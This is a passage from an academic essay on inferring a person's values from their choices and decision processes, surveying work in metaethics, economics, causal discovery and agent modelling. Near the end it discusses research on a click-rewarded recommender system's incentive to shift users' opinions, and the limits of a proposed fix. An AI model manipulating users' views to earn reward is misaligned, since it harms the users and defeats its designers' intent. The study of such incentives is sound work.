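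The first step is to find the *decision algorithm* that a brain implements, meaning a description of the brain in terms of beliefs, preferences and decisions. Ku's later outline, *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, requires a function that translates brain states into states of the algorithm, such that two routes to a decision always agree. One can let the brain run and then translate the result, or translate first and then run the algorithm. If T is one step of the brain's activity, A is one step of the algorithm and f is the translation, the requirement is

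f(T(b)) = A(f(b)) for every brain state b

For the donor, the first route is to let the neurons run until the donor signs the cheque, then translate this as "donate". The second is to translate the neurons' present state into q = 5, w = 2 and so on, then calculate that D = 1, which also gives "donate".

More than one algorithm may pass, so Ku prefers those that compress the brain's causal behaviour into a short description, have coherent probabilities, pursue their own goals well, and explain as much of the brain's behaviour as possible. These criteria are much stricter than compatibility with behaviour, the only requirement that Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate pairs had to meet. The preference for algorithms that pursue their goals well also counts against interpreting a donor as someone who detests every choice they make. But this preference assumes that people are fairly rational,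 which Ku calls charity.

The algorithm contains utility functions of different orders. A first-order utility function ranks outcomes, such as a village getting a well. A *higher-order utility function* ranks decisions about what to value or how to decide. For example, the donor might have a standard such as "care about people according to their need, not how moving their photographs are". Ku doesn't say what people's standards are, but she unofficially suspects that they amount to some form of reflective equilibrium, a state in which a person has adjusted their principles and particular judgments until they fit together.

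The second step works out what the person would value if they followed these standards better. Ku first tried to extract the standards from the brain and apply them directly, but decided that the brain is too messy for this. The final version simulates every possible continuation of the person, meaning every way in which their life and thinking could go on from now. It then combines the values that these future selves would have, using three weights:

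- **Optimality:** how well the continuation's decisions about what to value satisfy the person's higher-order standards.
- **Agential identity:** how free the continuation is from distortion, so that its values are still this person's and not a stranger's.
- **Likelihood:** how probable the continuation is.

Here is a simplified case with three continuations of the donor. The numbers are invented, and the last column multiplies the three weights.

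| What the donor does next | Final w | Optimality | Identity | Likelihood | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks past gifts against the standard about need | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Watches many fundraising films | 3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Gives the matter little thought | 2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.12 |

If likelihood were the only weight, the average w would be 2.4, mostly because of the films. With all three weights, it is about 1.88, because the films count for little. Ku's own method combines whole utility functions, with the kind of rule economists use to combine different people's preferences, but the effect of the weights is similar.

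The way the weights combine also affects whether the donor should give. The baseline donor gives whenever w is above about 1.78, so an average of 1.88 means that the donor should give. Without the likelihood weight, the average falls to 1.75 and the donor should refuse. Someone has to decide how much likelihood should count, and the donor's standards may not determine the answer.

### Telling a distortion from a value

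This view depends heavily on what counts as a distortion. A reader of Ku's 2019 outline asked how anyone could measure distortion. Ku replied that she wanted to capture the changes in value that come from satisfying a person's higher-order criteria. Distortions are changes with any other cause, such as noise, bias or mere association.

This did not satisfy the reader, who said one person's bias may be another's taste. The same problem also seemed to arise for the higher-order criteria, since someone would have to decide whether a criterion was itself rational or a distortion. The reader added that people's distortions are much of what makes them unique.

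Ku answered that she could only repeat the definition. A distortion is a change in value "not governed by satisfying higher-order decision criteria", and she expects this to cover noise and bias. The definition isn't meant to identify everything irrational about a person. A simulation has to put the person in particular circumstances, and the identity weight corrects for the influence of those circumstances. If a person ends up rejecting one of their criteria, Ku would not call that criterion a distortion. She compares it to a reason that other reasons have overruled. People can judge whether a criterion is rational, but only by using another criterion, or the same one if it applies to itself. She also doubts that any norms are universal to all agents. She expects a lot of overlap between people because of their shared evolution, with some differences from upbringing and environment.

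Ku's answer makes progress. Suppose two donors both raise w, their weight on helping, from 2 to 3. One has noticed that distant villagers need water as badly as anyone nearby, and holds the standard that equal need deserves equal concern. The other has watched a film with sad music. The invariance criterion treats the two changes alike because w changed in both. Under Ku's definition, the first change reveals the donor's values and the second distorts them. The difference is in what caused each change, so an observer doesn't need an opinion about how much people ought to care about villagers.

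The observer has to use judgment again to identify the standards. Perhaps the second donor has no rule against being moved by films and has always treated strong feelings as a sign of what matters. "Care about whatever moves you" could then be one of this donor's standards, which the film would satisfy, or it could be a bad habit the donor has never examined. Ku would use the best-fitting algorithm to settle this, but the result depends on how much the selection of that algorithm rewards short descriptions, coherence and rationality.

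A standard can also rule out criticism of itself. Another reader asked Ku about people whose social position makes them want to keep their moral views closed to further reflection. Ku counted such status games among the biases her theory avoids, since it follows only correct reasoning from the person's own norms. But a wish never to reconsider one's views has the form of a higher-order preference. If it really is one of the person's standards, the definition of distortion gives no reason to dismiss it, and only the person's other standards could overrule it.

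So the definition stops the regress as a procedure, because a brain has a limited number of standards and a program with a full list of them would eventually finish checking, but it does not stop the regress of justification. The check may end at a standard that no other standard assesses, which then counts only because the person has it. It may also end at a standard that passes its own test, but incompatible standards can do that equally well. "Believe what the elders teach" passes if the elders teach it, and "believe what survives argument" may survive argument. Ku seems willing to accept this, since she doesn't offer a standard that binds everyone. Her account replaces the observer's view of what the person should want with the person's own view, and leaves open why that view has the final authority. Gary Watson made the same complaint against Frankfurt in 1975, arguing that a desire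 does not gain authority merely by being about another desire.

The definition has an unwelcome consequence for parenthood. Suppose a woman who never wanted to love anyone more than her work has a child and comes to love the child more. If hormones and months of close contact caused the change, and none of her earlier standards called for it, then her love for her child is a distortion in Ku's sense. Ku allows that a standard can take a person's current state into account, so a mother who held the standard "stand by the people I have come to love" would have grounds to keep the love once she had it. But the change itself would still lower the weight of every continuation in which she became a mother.

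### Whether the standards stay fixed

A defender of the invariance criterion can accept much of this and claim that it supports the criterion. On this reply, the person's values are the standards, and these stay fixed while ordinary wants change. Let H be the rule by which the donor revises the weight on helping:

new w = H(old w, what the donor has learned)

When the donor realises that photographs have influenced past gifts and lowers w from 2 to 1.5, H stays the same. Likewise, the man who came to care about his neighbours may have believed all along that nobody deserves contempt without a reason, and then found out that he had no reason for his.

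The reply looks like the absorption argument, but H has more content if the donor could describe it before learning about the photographs. An observer could then predict the change in w, as with the rats that lacked sodium. A standard that people only claim to hold would fail the criterion's second condition, because their choices don't depend on it.

Standards can also change. A woman whose parents taught her to settle moral questions by scripture may go to university and come to settle them by argument. If university counts as an informational intervention, her first standard did not stay fixed. The defender could reply that she always wanted to follow the most reliable guide, and only changed her mind about which guide that was. That may be true, but each more general standard is more likely to stay fixed and less useful to anyone trying to act for her. "Want what is worth wanting" would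 probably stay fixed under every intervention short of direct changes to her brain, but an assistant could not use it to decide whether to pay for a well.

One alternative is to measure how much change a standard can withstand. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, proposes something similar for deciding when an AI system is committed to a norm. When its internal constraints change, a committed system changes its strategy to keep performing as well as its resources allow. The constraints under which it fails show how strong the commitment is. Under this proposal, a donor who normally reads audits but asks a trusted friend when exhausted would show a commitment to giving well. A graded measure is more realistic than a demand for perfect stability, but as a test of values it would still favour stubbornness, since a fanatic who found a way to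 pursue the cause in every condition would score highly.

Conflict between standards is harder to deal with than change in them. Suppose the donor believes that equal need deserves equal concern and that people should put their own community first. If the donor starts by reflecting on equality, loyalty to the community may come to look like prejudice, and w rises to 3. If the donor starts with loyalty, concern for strangers may look like neglect of duty, and w falls to 1. One of the donor's own standards governs each change, so neither is a distortion. Even if both standards have stayed fixed for decades, the donor's eventual values depend on which one came to mind first.

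Ku's method would simulate both futures and look for a compromise. In the discussion of her outline, a reader noticed that the method ranked outcomes without measuring how much better one was than another, so it could not choose between a middling outcome and an even chance of the best or the worst. Ku agreed and said she would probably have to make the rankings cover gambles too. An assistant could then compare a modest gift that partly satisfies both of the donor's standards with a gamble that might satisfy one of them completely. The answer would still depend on how much weight each future receives, and the donor's two standards imply different weights.

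## Rules for choosing the interventions

Ku lets the person's own standards decide which changes count, but those standards may conflict. Without such a rule, the selection argument applies, and whoever chooses the interventions can obtain almost any list of values. A defender of the invariance criterion therefore needs a rule that fixes the set of interventions before anyone sees the result. Ideally, the rule would not depend on anyone's opinion about what people ought to want.

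### Letting the data group the mechanisms

If a change of circumstances usually alters only a few mechanisms, an observer could watch a person in many circumstances and record which mechanisms change. Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022) use this idea in *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* to work out which variables cause which. They start with data from several environments, such as different places, years or experiments. For each candidate causal diagram, they count the mechanisms that differ between each pair of environments. The total over all pairs is the diagram's *Mechanism Shift Score*, and they choose the diagram with the lowest score.

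When the charities got worse but people responded to audits as before, the diagram in which audits cause donations scores 1 because one of its mechanisms changed, and the reverse diagram scores 2 because both of its mechanisms changed. Perry and colleagues prove that, barring exact coincidences, the true diagram always has the lower score when there are two variables and exactly one mechanism changes. If both mechanisms change, or neither does, the diagrams have the same score.

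With more variables, it takes more environments to find the true diagram. Let N be the number of candidate diagrams, n an even number of environments, and ρ the chance that any given mechanism differs between two environments. The probability of singling out the true diagram is then at least

1 − N × (1 − ρ(1 − ρ))^(n/2)

For example, there are six possible diagrams if a donor's mood, beliefs and donations are all directly linked. With 40 environments, the guarantee is 98% at ρ = 0.5 but only 9% at ρ = 0.1 or ρ = 0.9, so very rare and very frequent changes are equally unhelpful.

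Perry and colleagues also tried the method on measurements of 11 proteins under nine experimental conditions. The directions they found mostly matched the accepted network, and the mismatches involved links whose direction other researchers also dispute. An earlier theorem about two variables required both the cause and the effect's response to it to vary across environments. Reizinger, Guo and colleagues (2024) prove in *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* that variation in either one is enough.

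An observer could keep the same kind of record for the donor. Suppose that over a year, audits change only the believed benefit q, quarrels and poor sleep change only the emotional gain g, and nothing changes w, δ or λ. The observer can then sort the five components into three groups without having any opinion about charity. But this sorting doesn't show which group contains the donor's values. The unchanged components might be values, or they might be habits that nothing happened to disturb.

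The year also included no fundraising film, and such a film would have moved w out of the third group. Someone has to decide which environments to include, but Perry and colleagues assume that the data already come divided into environments. If the observer avoided this choice by using whatever variation occurs in a person's life, someone with an uneventful life would have more values than someone who had lived through a war, only because less had happened to her.

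The method has other assumptions that people may not satisfy. All the environments must share one causal diagram, and within an environment no hidden factor may affect two variables. Mechanisms must also change independently, so if g and δ always changed together, that would be evidence against the assumption, not evidence that they form a natural group. Perry and colleagues admit that sparsity is hard to verify. They also expect it to depend on the level of detail, since no mechanisms would shift in a complete physical description, while all of them might shift in a very crude one.

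### Requiring agreement under every condition

In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008; final version 2009), the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel rank options by people's choices alone, without using components of the decision process. They leave two options unranked when the choices conflict.

They describe a choice situation as a pair (X, d). X is the menu, and d is an *ancillary condition*, a feature of the situation that may affect the choice but that an adviser does not treat as relevant to how good the options are. Examples are the time at which someone asks the question and which option is the default. C(X, d) is the set of options the person is willing to choose in that situation, and G is the collection of situations whose choices the adviser takes as guidance. They then define the relation P*:

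x P* y if y is not in C(X, d) for any situation (X, d) in G whose menu contains both x and y

Option x ranks above option y if the person never chooses y when x is available. The person need not choose x either, since a third option may be better than both.

This relation can't contain a cycle if G includes the menu of all the options in that cycle. Suppose x ranked above y, y above z, and z above x. On a menu of all three, the presence of x would rule out choosing y, y would rule out z, and z would rule out x. But the person must choose something, so the cycle is impossible. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that P* never overrules a choice in G. If the person picks an option from a menu under some condition, nothing else on that menu ranks above it. Every other ranking with this property settles fewer pairs than P*.

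The drawback is that P* may determine very little. Suppose the donor has some money and four options: give it to a water charity, give it to the same charity through an agency that keeps half, give it to a malaria charity, or keep it. Under each condition, the donor picks the highest-ranked option available.

| Condition | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| After reading audits | malaria, water, agency, keep |
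| After a film about water | water, agency, malaria, keep |
| Angry | keep, malaria, water, agency |

Giving to the water charity directly beats using the agency in every row, but the order of each of the other five pairs of options is reversed in at least one row. An adviser can therefore conclude from P* only that the donor should not use the agency. Bernheim and Rangel prove that P* approaches an ordinary preference ranking as the effects of conditions shrink. This makes P* most informative about people whose choices hardly vary, although they have the least need for it.

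An adviser can rank more pairs by removing suspect situations from G, which Bernheim and Rangel call pruning. Removing anger ranks four of the six pairs and puts keeping the money last. Removing the film instead settles the order of the charities, with malaria first, but not whether to give at all. Removing both gives a complete ranking.

Bernheim and Rangel's main reason for disregarding a choice is that the person misunderstood the options. The person may have overlooked an option, forgotten a relevant fact or wrongly predicted the consequences. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left and are injured by traffic from the right, but nobody concludes from this that they wanted to be hit. In their work on addiction, Bernheim and Rangel argue that repeated drug use causes a brain system that predicts rewards to malfunction around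 cues associated with the drug. They would therefore disregard choices made near those cues and rely on choices made elsewhere, such as a decision to commit to abstinence in advance.

This reason covers only some of the donor's cases. If the film exaggerated how long wells last, the choice that followed it is suspect. If anger makes the donor forget what the charities do, the angry refusal is suspect too. But an angry donor may answer every question about the charities correctly and still refuse. Then there is no misunderstanding to correct, and the refusal stays in G.

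Bernheim and Rangel find problems with other reasons for pruning. An adviser could keep only choices that are consistent with one another, but every choice is consistent with itself, so someone has to decide how large the consistent group must be. An adviser could also follow the choice the person makes under most conditions. But there is no neutral way to count conditions, and a rare condition may be the one in which the person sees the options most clearly.

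Before pruning, someone has to decide what counts as a condition and what counts as part of an option. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would change if someone else chose on the person's behalf. A red car stays red whoever chooses it, so its colour is part of the option. The time at which the person chooses is a condition, because it describes the person's own act of choosing. They do not treat hunger as a condition, because it affects what consuming the option is like. A donor's anger could be classified either way, because the donor chooses while angry and giving may also feel worse in that state. Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts will draw this line differently, and claim only that their method shows where the disagreement lies.

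### Learning from people whose choices do not vary

Some people choose the same thing whatever the condition. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) uses these people's choices to estimate what everyone else wants. Its main example is a large American company's pension plan, which began enrolling new employees automatically in April 1998. Before the change, employees had to opt in, and 49.1% did. Afterwards, 85.9% stayed enrolled rather than opting out. The default clearly affected many employees, so neither figure directly shows how many wanted to join.

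Goldin and Reck call the default a *frame*, meaning a feature of the situation that affects choices but not preferences. They make four assumptions:

- What an employee prefers does not depend on the frame.
- The employees who faced one frame were similar to those who faced the other.
- Employees who would choose the same option under both frames prefer that option.
- The frame pushes nobody in the opposite direction, so no employee would join under opt-in but leave under opt-out.

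The 49.1% who joined when they had to opt in would then have joined under either default, and the 14.1% who left when they had to opt out would have stayed out under either. Together they are the 63.2% whom the default does not affect, and 49.1/63.2, or 77.7%, of them prefer to be enrolled. Goldin and Reck can calculate this share even though each employee faced only one default, which leaves them unable to tell exactly which employees belong to the group.

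The other 36.8% go along with the default, so we can't tell from their choices alone what they want. Conclusions about all the employees therefore depend on further assumptions.

| Assumption | Share of all employees who prefer to enrol |
|---|---|
| The first three assumptions only | 35.0% to 100% |
| All four | 49.1% to 85.9% |
| All four, and affected employees want the same as unaffected ones of the same pay, age, sex and race | 75.0% |
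| All four, and people follow the default when little is at stake for them | 69.2% |

Goldin and Reck found evidence that employees affected by the default and unaffected employees want different things. In groups of employees that the default affected less, a larger share of the unaffected members wanted to enrol. If affected and unaffected employees wanted the same things, the share who want to enrol would be 77.7%.

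They also propose making the frame weaker without changing what people want, for example by simplifying the opt-out form. In an invented example about internet privacy, this raises the percentage of all customers who are unaffected by the default from 75% to 95%, and the percentage who are both unaffected and want to share their data from 40% to 45%. So a quarter of the newly unaffected customers (5% out of 20%) want to share their data. The calculation requires another exclusion restriction, that the simpler form changes how people respond to the default but not what they prefer.

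The method fails if the same bias acts under every frame. Suppose some employees decline to enrol under either default only because they give too little weight to the future. The method would count them as people who prefer not to enrol. Goldin and Reck acknowledge this, and note that the method corrects only for mistakes that the observed frames cause.

The first of the four assumptions is harder to accept when the method is applied to values. It is easy to accept for a pension default, since few people would want to save more just because of how a form is designed. Goldin and Reck contrast this with a person who chooses hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer. The season changes what the person wants, so it isn't a frame. An observer who treats anger as a frame has to assume that anger doesn't change what donors want, which is the point in dispute. The results also describe a population,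 so they could show that most people want to help but not whether this donor does.

### Asking the person

The donor could decide which interventions to use by naming the conditions that distort their judgment, but their answer may also change with their mood. Bernheim and Rangel considered a version of this idea, in which people choose between their own choices, and rejected it.

A person's choice between two options can depend on when they make it. For instance, someone might plan on Monday to skip dessert on Tuesday, but want the dessert when Tuesday comes. If we ask which choice should count, they have to answer at some particular time. An answer given on Monday or earlier comes from someone who is not facing the dessert, so it is no more neutral than the plan to skip it. We could ask which answer deserves priority, but the reply would be another choice made at another time, and this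 could go on indefinitely. Adding all these answers to G as ordinary choices can create new conflicts but cannot remove old ones.

This objection is strongest if the donor gives opposite instructions when calm and when angry, because an adviser who follows the calm instructions has already taken a side. But the donor might say "Ignore me when I am angry" in both states. Requiring instructions to agree across conditions is stricter than trusting those given in a single condition. Instructions may meet this requirement even when choices don't, because a person can refuse a request in anger while knowing that they will regret it.

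A person's instructions about which moods to ignore can be mistaken even if she gives the same ones in every mood. Suppose a woman's parents taught her that anger is shameful, and she always tells everyone to ignore what she wants when she is angry. If she admits that her husband treats her badly only when she is angry, following her instruction would mean ignoring her best judgment.

People report simple misunderstandings more reliably. Bernheim and Rangel accept as evidence a person's statement that they misread the options, and an adviser can check it by testing what the person knew. The adviser has no similar test for the statement "I was too angry to know what I wanted."

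### Common opinion and the true self

Friends and relatives often judge which of a person's moods or choices are out of character, and Armstrong and Mindermann thought such judgments agree fairly well. A rule based on common opinion would be to ask many people which conditions distort what a person wants, and remove those that most of them named. Bernheim and Rangel use a limited version of this rule. They call a situation "provisionally suspect" if reasonable people would agree that it makes the options hard to understand, and they let anyone who disagrees ask for evidence.

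In *Value Judgments and the True Self*, the psychologists George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe (2014) asked participants whether a change in someone's behaviour reflected that person's "true self", the person they really were deep down. Participants were more likely to see the true self in a change for the better than in a change for the worse.

What counted as better depended on who was judging. The second study included changes that liberals and conservatives would evaluate differently, and participants tended to see the true self in behaviour that matched their own moral values. A third study described a man whose beliefs and feelings about homosexuality conflicted. In one version he believed it was wrong but was attracted to men, and in another he believed it was acceptable but had negative feelings about it. Participants' own views of homosexuality influenced which side of the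 man they saw as his true self, so they were not simply treating either beliefs or feelings as the true self.

These findings are a serious problem for a rule based on common opinion. Suppose the film raises the donor's weight on helping from 2 to 3. Someone who thinks people should care more about distant strangers may feel that the film has brought out the donor's true self, while someone who thinks people should help those close to them first may call it manipulation. A vote would mostly measure how many people hold each moral view. Even if everyone agreed, they might be attributing their own idea of goodness to a person who did not share it, so the rule could assign kind values to a cruel man because his neighbours were kind.

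Common opinion may be more reliable on narrower questions, such as whether a tired person could have understood a complicated form. Moral views are less likely to influence the answer, and other evidence can correct it.

### The inner rational agent

The idea of a true self hidden beneath moods and mistakes also appears in economics. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise economists who treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without those mistakes. Following the philosopher Daniel Hausman, they call this *preference purification*. They argue that it depends on picturing a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Psychology explains how the shell distorts choices, but the economists do not explain how the agent inside forms its preferences or why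 it would be rational.

An inconsistency between two valuations doesn't show which one is wrong. In one experiment, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave some students a coffee mug and asked at what prices they would sell it. They asked other students to choose between a mug and various amounts of money. Both groups faced the same options, a mug or some money, but the median value was $7.12 for sellers and $3.12 for choosers. The difference is hard to justify, but it doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

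The same problem arises in the Allais paradox. Many people prefer $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10% chance of $2,500,000 to an 11% chance of $500,000. To satisfy the standard theory of choice under risk, they must change one of these preferences, but changing either one would do.

Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are uncontroversial. If two companies sell the same electricity, a customer who picks the more expensive tariff has made a mistake, because the tariffs can be ranked by price without asking what the customer thinks. No similar ranking exists for a mug and $5.

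This criticism affects some rules more than others. P* requires no assumptions about an inner agent, and would leave the mug and $5 unranked if the same person chose differently in the two situations. Pruning misunderstood choices does not require an inner agent with complete and consistent preferences either. The criticism applies more to Goldin and Reck's method, because they assign a preference to every employee, including those who follow the default. If those employees have no preference about enrolling, the estimates for the whole workforce are meaningless. Goldin and Reck anticipate this view and suggest that anyone who holds it should stop at the 77.7%, which describes only the employees whom the default does not affect.

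The invariance criterion also looks for something stable inside the person, but it requires only that this component stay fixed and affect choices, not that it be rational. For example, a donor might have a stable concern for others that breaks the rules of standard choice theory. So the criticism does not refute the criterion, but its defenders still have to show that such a component exists.

### What each rule leaves to judgment

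Every rule requires a judgment about values. The rules differ in how much depends on that judgment, how many people would accept it, and whether anyone can check it. The table's estimates of acceptance are rough.

| Rule | What someone must still assume | How much this decides | Likely acceptance | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group mechanisms that shift together | The recorded environments are the right ones, and the stable group contains the values | Almost everything | Low | More data can test the grouping but not the label |
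| Require agreement, and remove misunderstood choices | Choices based on a misunderstanding should not count | Little, so many pairs stay unranked | Very high | Test what the person knew |
| Learn from people the frame does not affect | The frame does not change what people want, and no bias acts under every frame | A great deal | High for defaults, low for moods | Observe choices under more frames, which tests only part of it |
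| Follow the person's instructions | The state in which the person gives them has authority | Whatever the instructions cover | Fairly high for calm adults | Ask again in other states |
| Follow common opinion | Other people's moral views are a guide to this person's values | Most disputed cases | High only among people with similar morals | Compare judges who hold opposing views |

Removing misunderstood choices requires the smallest assumption, which is that people are better served by choices they make with a correct understanding of the options. This is still a value judgment, but people who disagree about charity, loss aversion and anger could all accept it, and they could settle many disputes about particular choices by finding out what the person knew. However, the rule does not apply to people who understand their options and still choose differently from one mood to the next.

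An adviser can combine a test for false beliefs with the donor's own instructions. Suppose the test shows that the film made the donor believe wells last twice as long as they do. The adviser ignores the choices the donor made after watching it. The malaria charity then ranks above the water charity, because the donor prefers it both after reading audits and when angry. The adviser still doesn't know whether the donor wants to give at all, because when angry, the donor would rather keep the money. If the donor says, both when calm and when angry, that angry refusals should not count, the adviser has good reason to send the money to the malaria charity. If the angry donor insists on being obeyed, the adviser has to decide whether anger has distorted what the donor wants or changed it.

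## Whether changing information separates ends from means

People object less to correcting a donor's false beliefs than to overruling the donor's anger, because they expect a correction to leave the donor's real aims unchanged. A *final value* is something a person wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental value* is something wanted for its effects. A donor who wants people to have clean water may want to fund one charity's wells for that purpose. If the donor learns that the wells run dry within a year, the donor should lose the wish to fund them but still want people to have clean water.

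This suggests a test in which an observer tells people something new and treats the wants that don't change as their final values. For this to work, the observer has to know that the message changed only people's beliefs. Suppose a charity tells a donor that women in a village spend four hours a day fetching water. The donor may now expect a well to do more good, or may care more about the women, or both. Any of these could explain a larger gift. To choose between them, the observer has to separate the donor's beliefs from the donor's values, which is what the test was supposed to do.

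### Inferring beliefs from a known goal

An observer who knows what someone wants can infer a great deal about what they believe. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt in which the observer knows an agent's goal, intervenes on its surroundings in many ways, and tells the agent about each intervention.

For example, a doctor who cares only about curing patients chooses between two drugs. The first works only in people who carry a certain gene, and the second works equally well in everyone. The observer varies the share of patients who carry the gene and finds that the doctor switches to the first drug when the share passes 50%. At that point the doctor must expect the same number of cures from each drug, and so must believe that the first drug cures carriers at twice the rate that the second drug cures anyone. If the agent responds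 almost optimally to each intervention, the observer can recover the agent's causal model of everything that affects its goal by repeating this across enough interventions.

The inference fails if the goal is uncertain. Perhaps the first drug has unpleasant side effects, and the doctor values a cure with it half as much as a cure with the second. Then 0.5 × 0.5 × r₁ = r₂, and the same switching point implies that the first drug works four times as well as the second.

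### Cutting off the effects

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose a test for final values that doesn't start from a known goal. They change how the world works, make sure the agent knows about the change, and see whether it adapts. They define agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that blocks a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

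In the paper's main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. The mouse goes right, but it would learn to go left if the cheese were usually on the left, or if the ice usually carried the mouse to the side it didn't choose. But if the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got cheese, it would stop adapting to the ice. So the mouse cares about where it ends up only as a means of getting cheese.

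To test whether an agent values some variable X for itself, an experimenter would do the following:

1. Change the mechanism that produces X, let the agent find out, and check that its policy changes.
2. Make each direct effect of X independent of X, and let the agent find out about this too. Since X can influence later events only through its direct effects, this cuts off everything downstream.
3. Change the mechanism for X again. If the policy still changes, the agent values X for itself.
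4. As a control, cut off the direct effects of the agent's decision. The policy should now stop responding. If it doesn't, the agent was not adapting in order to influence X.

Money is a good test case. Two workers can each take a job at a bakery or an orchard. The jobs are equally pleasant, and a worker with no reason to prefer either one always picks the bakery. The first worker wants money only for what it buys, while the second also likes having it. To cut off the effects of money, the experimenter gives everyone the same goods, closes the shops, and tells both workers about these changes.

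| Situation | Worker who wants only what money buys | Worker who also wants money itself |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery pays 100, orchard 60 | bakery | bakery |
| Bakery pays 60, orchard 100 | orchard | orchard |
| Same goods for all; bakery pays 100, orchard 60 | bakery | bakery |
| Same goods for all; bakery pays 60, orchard 100 | bakery | orchard |

The workers behave identically until the shops close, after which only the second still switches to whichever job pays more. As a control, the experimenter could pay both workers the same wage whichever job they took. Neither would then have a reason to change jobs when the wage changed.

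The result depends on listing all the effects of money. A third worker might want money because the neighbours admire people who earn a lot. Closing the shops wouldn't affect the admiration, so this worker would also move to the orchard, and an experimenter who had left admiration out of the model would conclude that the worker wanted money for its own sake. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that if a model leaves out what an agent really cares about but includes its direct causes, their method labels those causes as the agent's goals. This hardly matters for the mouse, but people also want money for security, independence and their children's future, and it would be hard to cut off all of these at once.

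The test also requires the agent to believe what the experimenter says. A worker who suspects that the shops will reopen next month has a good reason to keep earning, even if she wants money only for what it buys. Kenton and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that agents respond optimally to every change. Under that assumption and several other conditions, they prove that their method correctly identifies the agent's decisions and goals. Without the assumption, an experimenter has to find out what the worker believes, and so faces the original problem again. The worker might also keep earning out of habit if she has followed the highest wage for thirty years.

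Some systems can't adapt when their actions have different effects. If someone rewired a heater to cool the room, its thermostat would behave as before, although the designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would cool the room. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning the same way, because the trained system no longer adapts to such changes.

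### Response and invariance

This test is compatible with the invariance criterion because the two apply to different things. Kenton and colleagues test whether the agent's policy responds to a variable in the world, such as money. The invariance criterion tests whether a component of the decision process, such as the weight that the worker gives to money, stays the same. The second worker moves to the orchard because the pay has changed, while her weight on money has not. An observer could first cut off the effects of money to find out whether she wants it for itself, then check whether the weight stays the same after she hears other news.

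The two tests can also disagree. The man who came to care about his neighbours might now take a longer route home to avoid trampling their crops, even if nobody would know and he had nothing to gain. He values their welfare for itself by the test of cutting off effects, but his concern fails the invariance criterion. Anyone who separated ends from means by whether a concern survives new information would have to classify his as a means, although it is not a means to anything.

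Artificial systems can also have goals that depend on facts about the world. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) analyse a system that recommends posts and earns a reward for clicks. They say that an agent has an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable if its choice of action would still matter to its reward when the action could influence the reward only through that variable. The posts influence the user's opinions, and the opinions influence the clicks, so the system may have this incentive to change opinions. To remedy this, they suggest rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions.

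Kenton and colleagues later found an ambiguity in this remedy. If engineers build the model from past data on how users reacted to posts, a change in how posts influence users also changes the model's predictions, and therefore what the system is rewarded for. The system could therefore still adapt to how its posts influence opinions, even though the diagram of the redesigned system shows no path from the user's changed opinions to the reward.

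The case for the invariance criterion also drew on the principle that changing one mechanism leaves the others alone. Kenton and colleagues point out that an agent's decision rule breaks this principle, because an agent adapts to other mechanisms. If auditors start taking bribes and donors find out, the donors will stop trusting favorable audits, so a single change alters two mechanisms. A defender of the criterion can reply that the donors' weight on helping may stay fixed even though their decision rule changes. That may be right, but cutting off effects can't confirm it, because that test treats the whole decision rule as one mechanism.

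### How causes should guide evaluations

When new information changes someone's beliefs about causes, some of their evaluations should change and others should not. Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, offers a rule for telling which. For example, if a headache pill turned out to have no effect, having a headache should no longer make taking the pill more valuable. Vassend rejects the common view that a utility function only records whatever preferences a person has.

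Vassend defines the conditional value of x given y as the value that x adds when y is already present:

u(x | y) = u(x, y) − u(y)

Suppose a basket of goods is worth 10 to each of the original workers. The goods and the money together are worth 10 to the first worker, so the money adds 10 − 10 = 0. They are worth 13 to the second, so the money adds 3. Vassend notes that a variable that adds nothing once its direct effects are given can still matter through those effects. In this example, the subtraction gives the same answer as closing the shops.

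Vassend's main condition is that once an event's direct effects are given, nothing else should alter the value the event adds, except possibly its own causes. This mirrors the causal Markov condition, the standard principle that once an event's direct causes are given, nothing else changes its probability except its own effects. Vassend describes probability as something that "flows downstream" from causes to effects, and value as flowing upstream from effects to causes.

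He illustrates the condition with a patient who may receive an antibiotic. The drug can relieve symptoms but can also cause an adverse reaction, and both affect the length of the hospital stay and the patient's welfare. Some patients have a risk factor that makes a reaction more likely, so it matters to the doctor's decision about whether to give the drug. But if the doctor assumes either that the patient will have a reaction or that they won't, the risk factor should make no further difference to the drug's value. If researchers discover that the supposed risk factor doesn't cause reactions, it should stop mattering to the decision.

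Under this condition, the total value of an outcome is the sum of the values that each variable adds once its direct effects are given. In Vassend's invented numbers, high welfare adds 100, relief adds 10, a reaction subtracts 30 and a long stay subtracts 10. The antibiotic adds 5 if the patient gets relief without a reaction. If a patient receives the antibiotic, gets relief, has no reaction, leaves hospital quickly and has high welfare, the total is 100 + 10 + 5 = 115.

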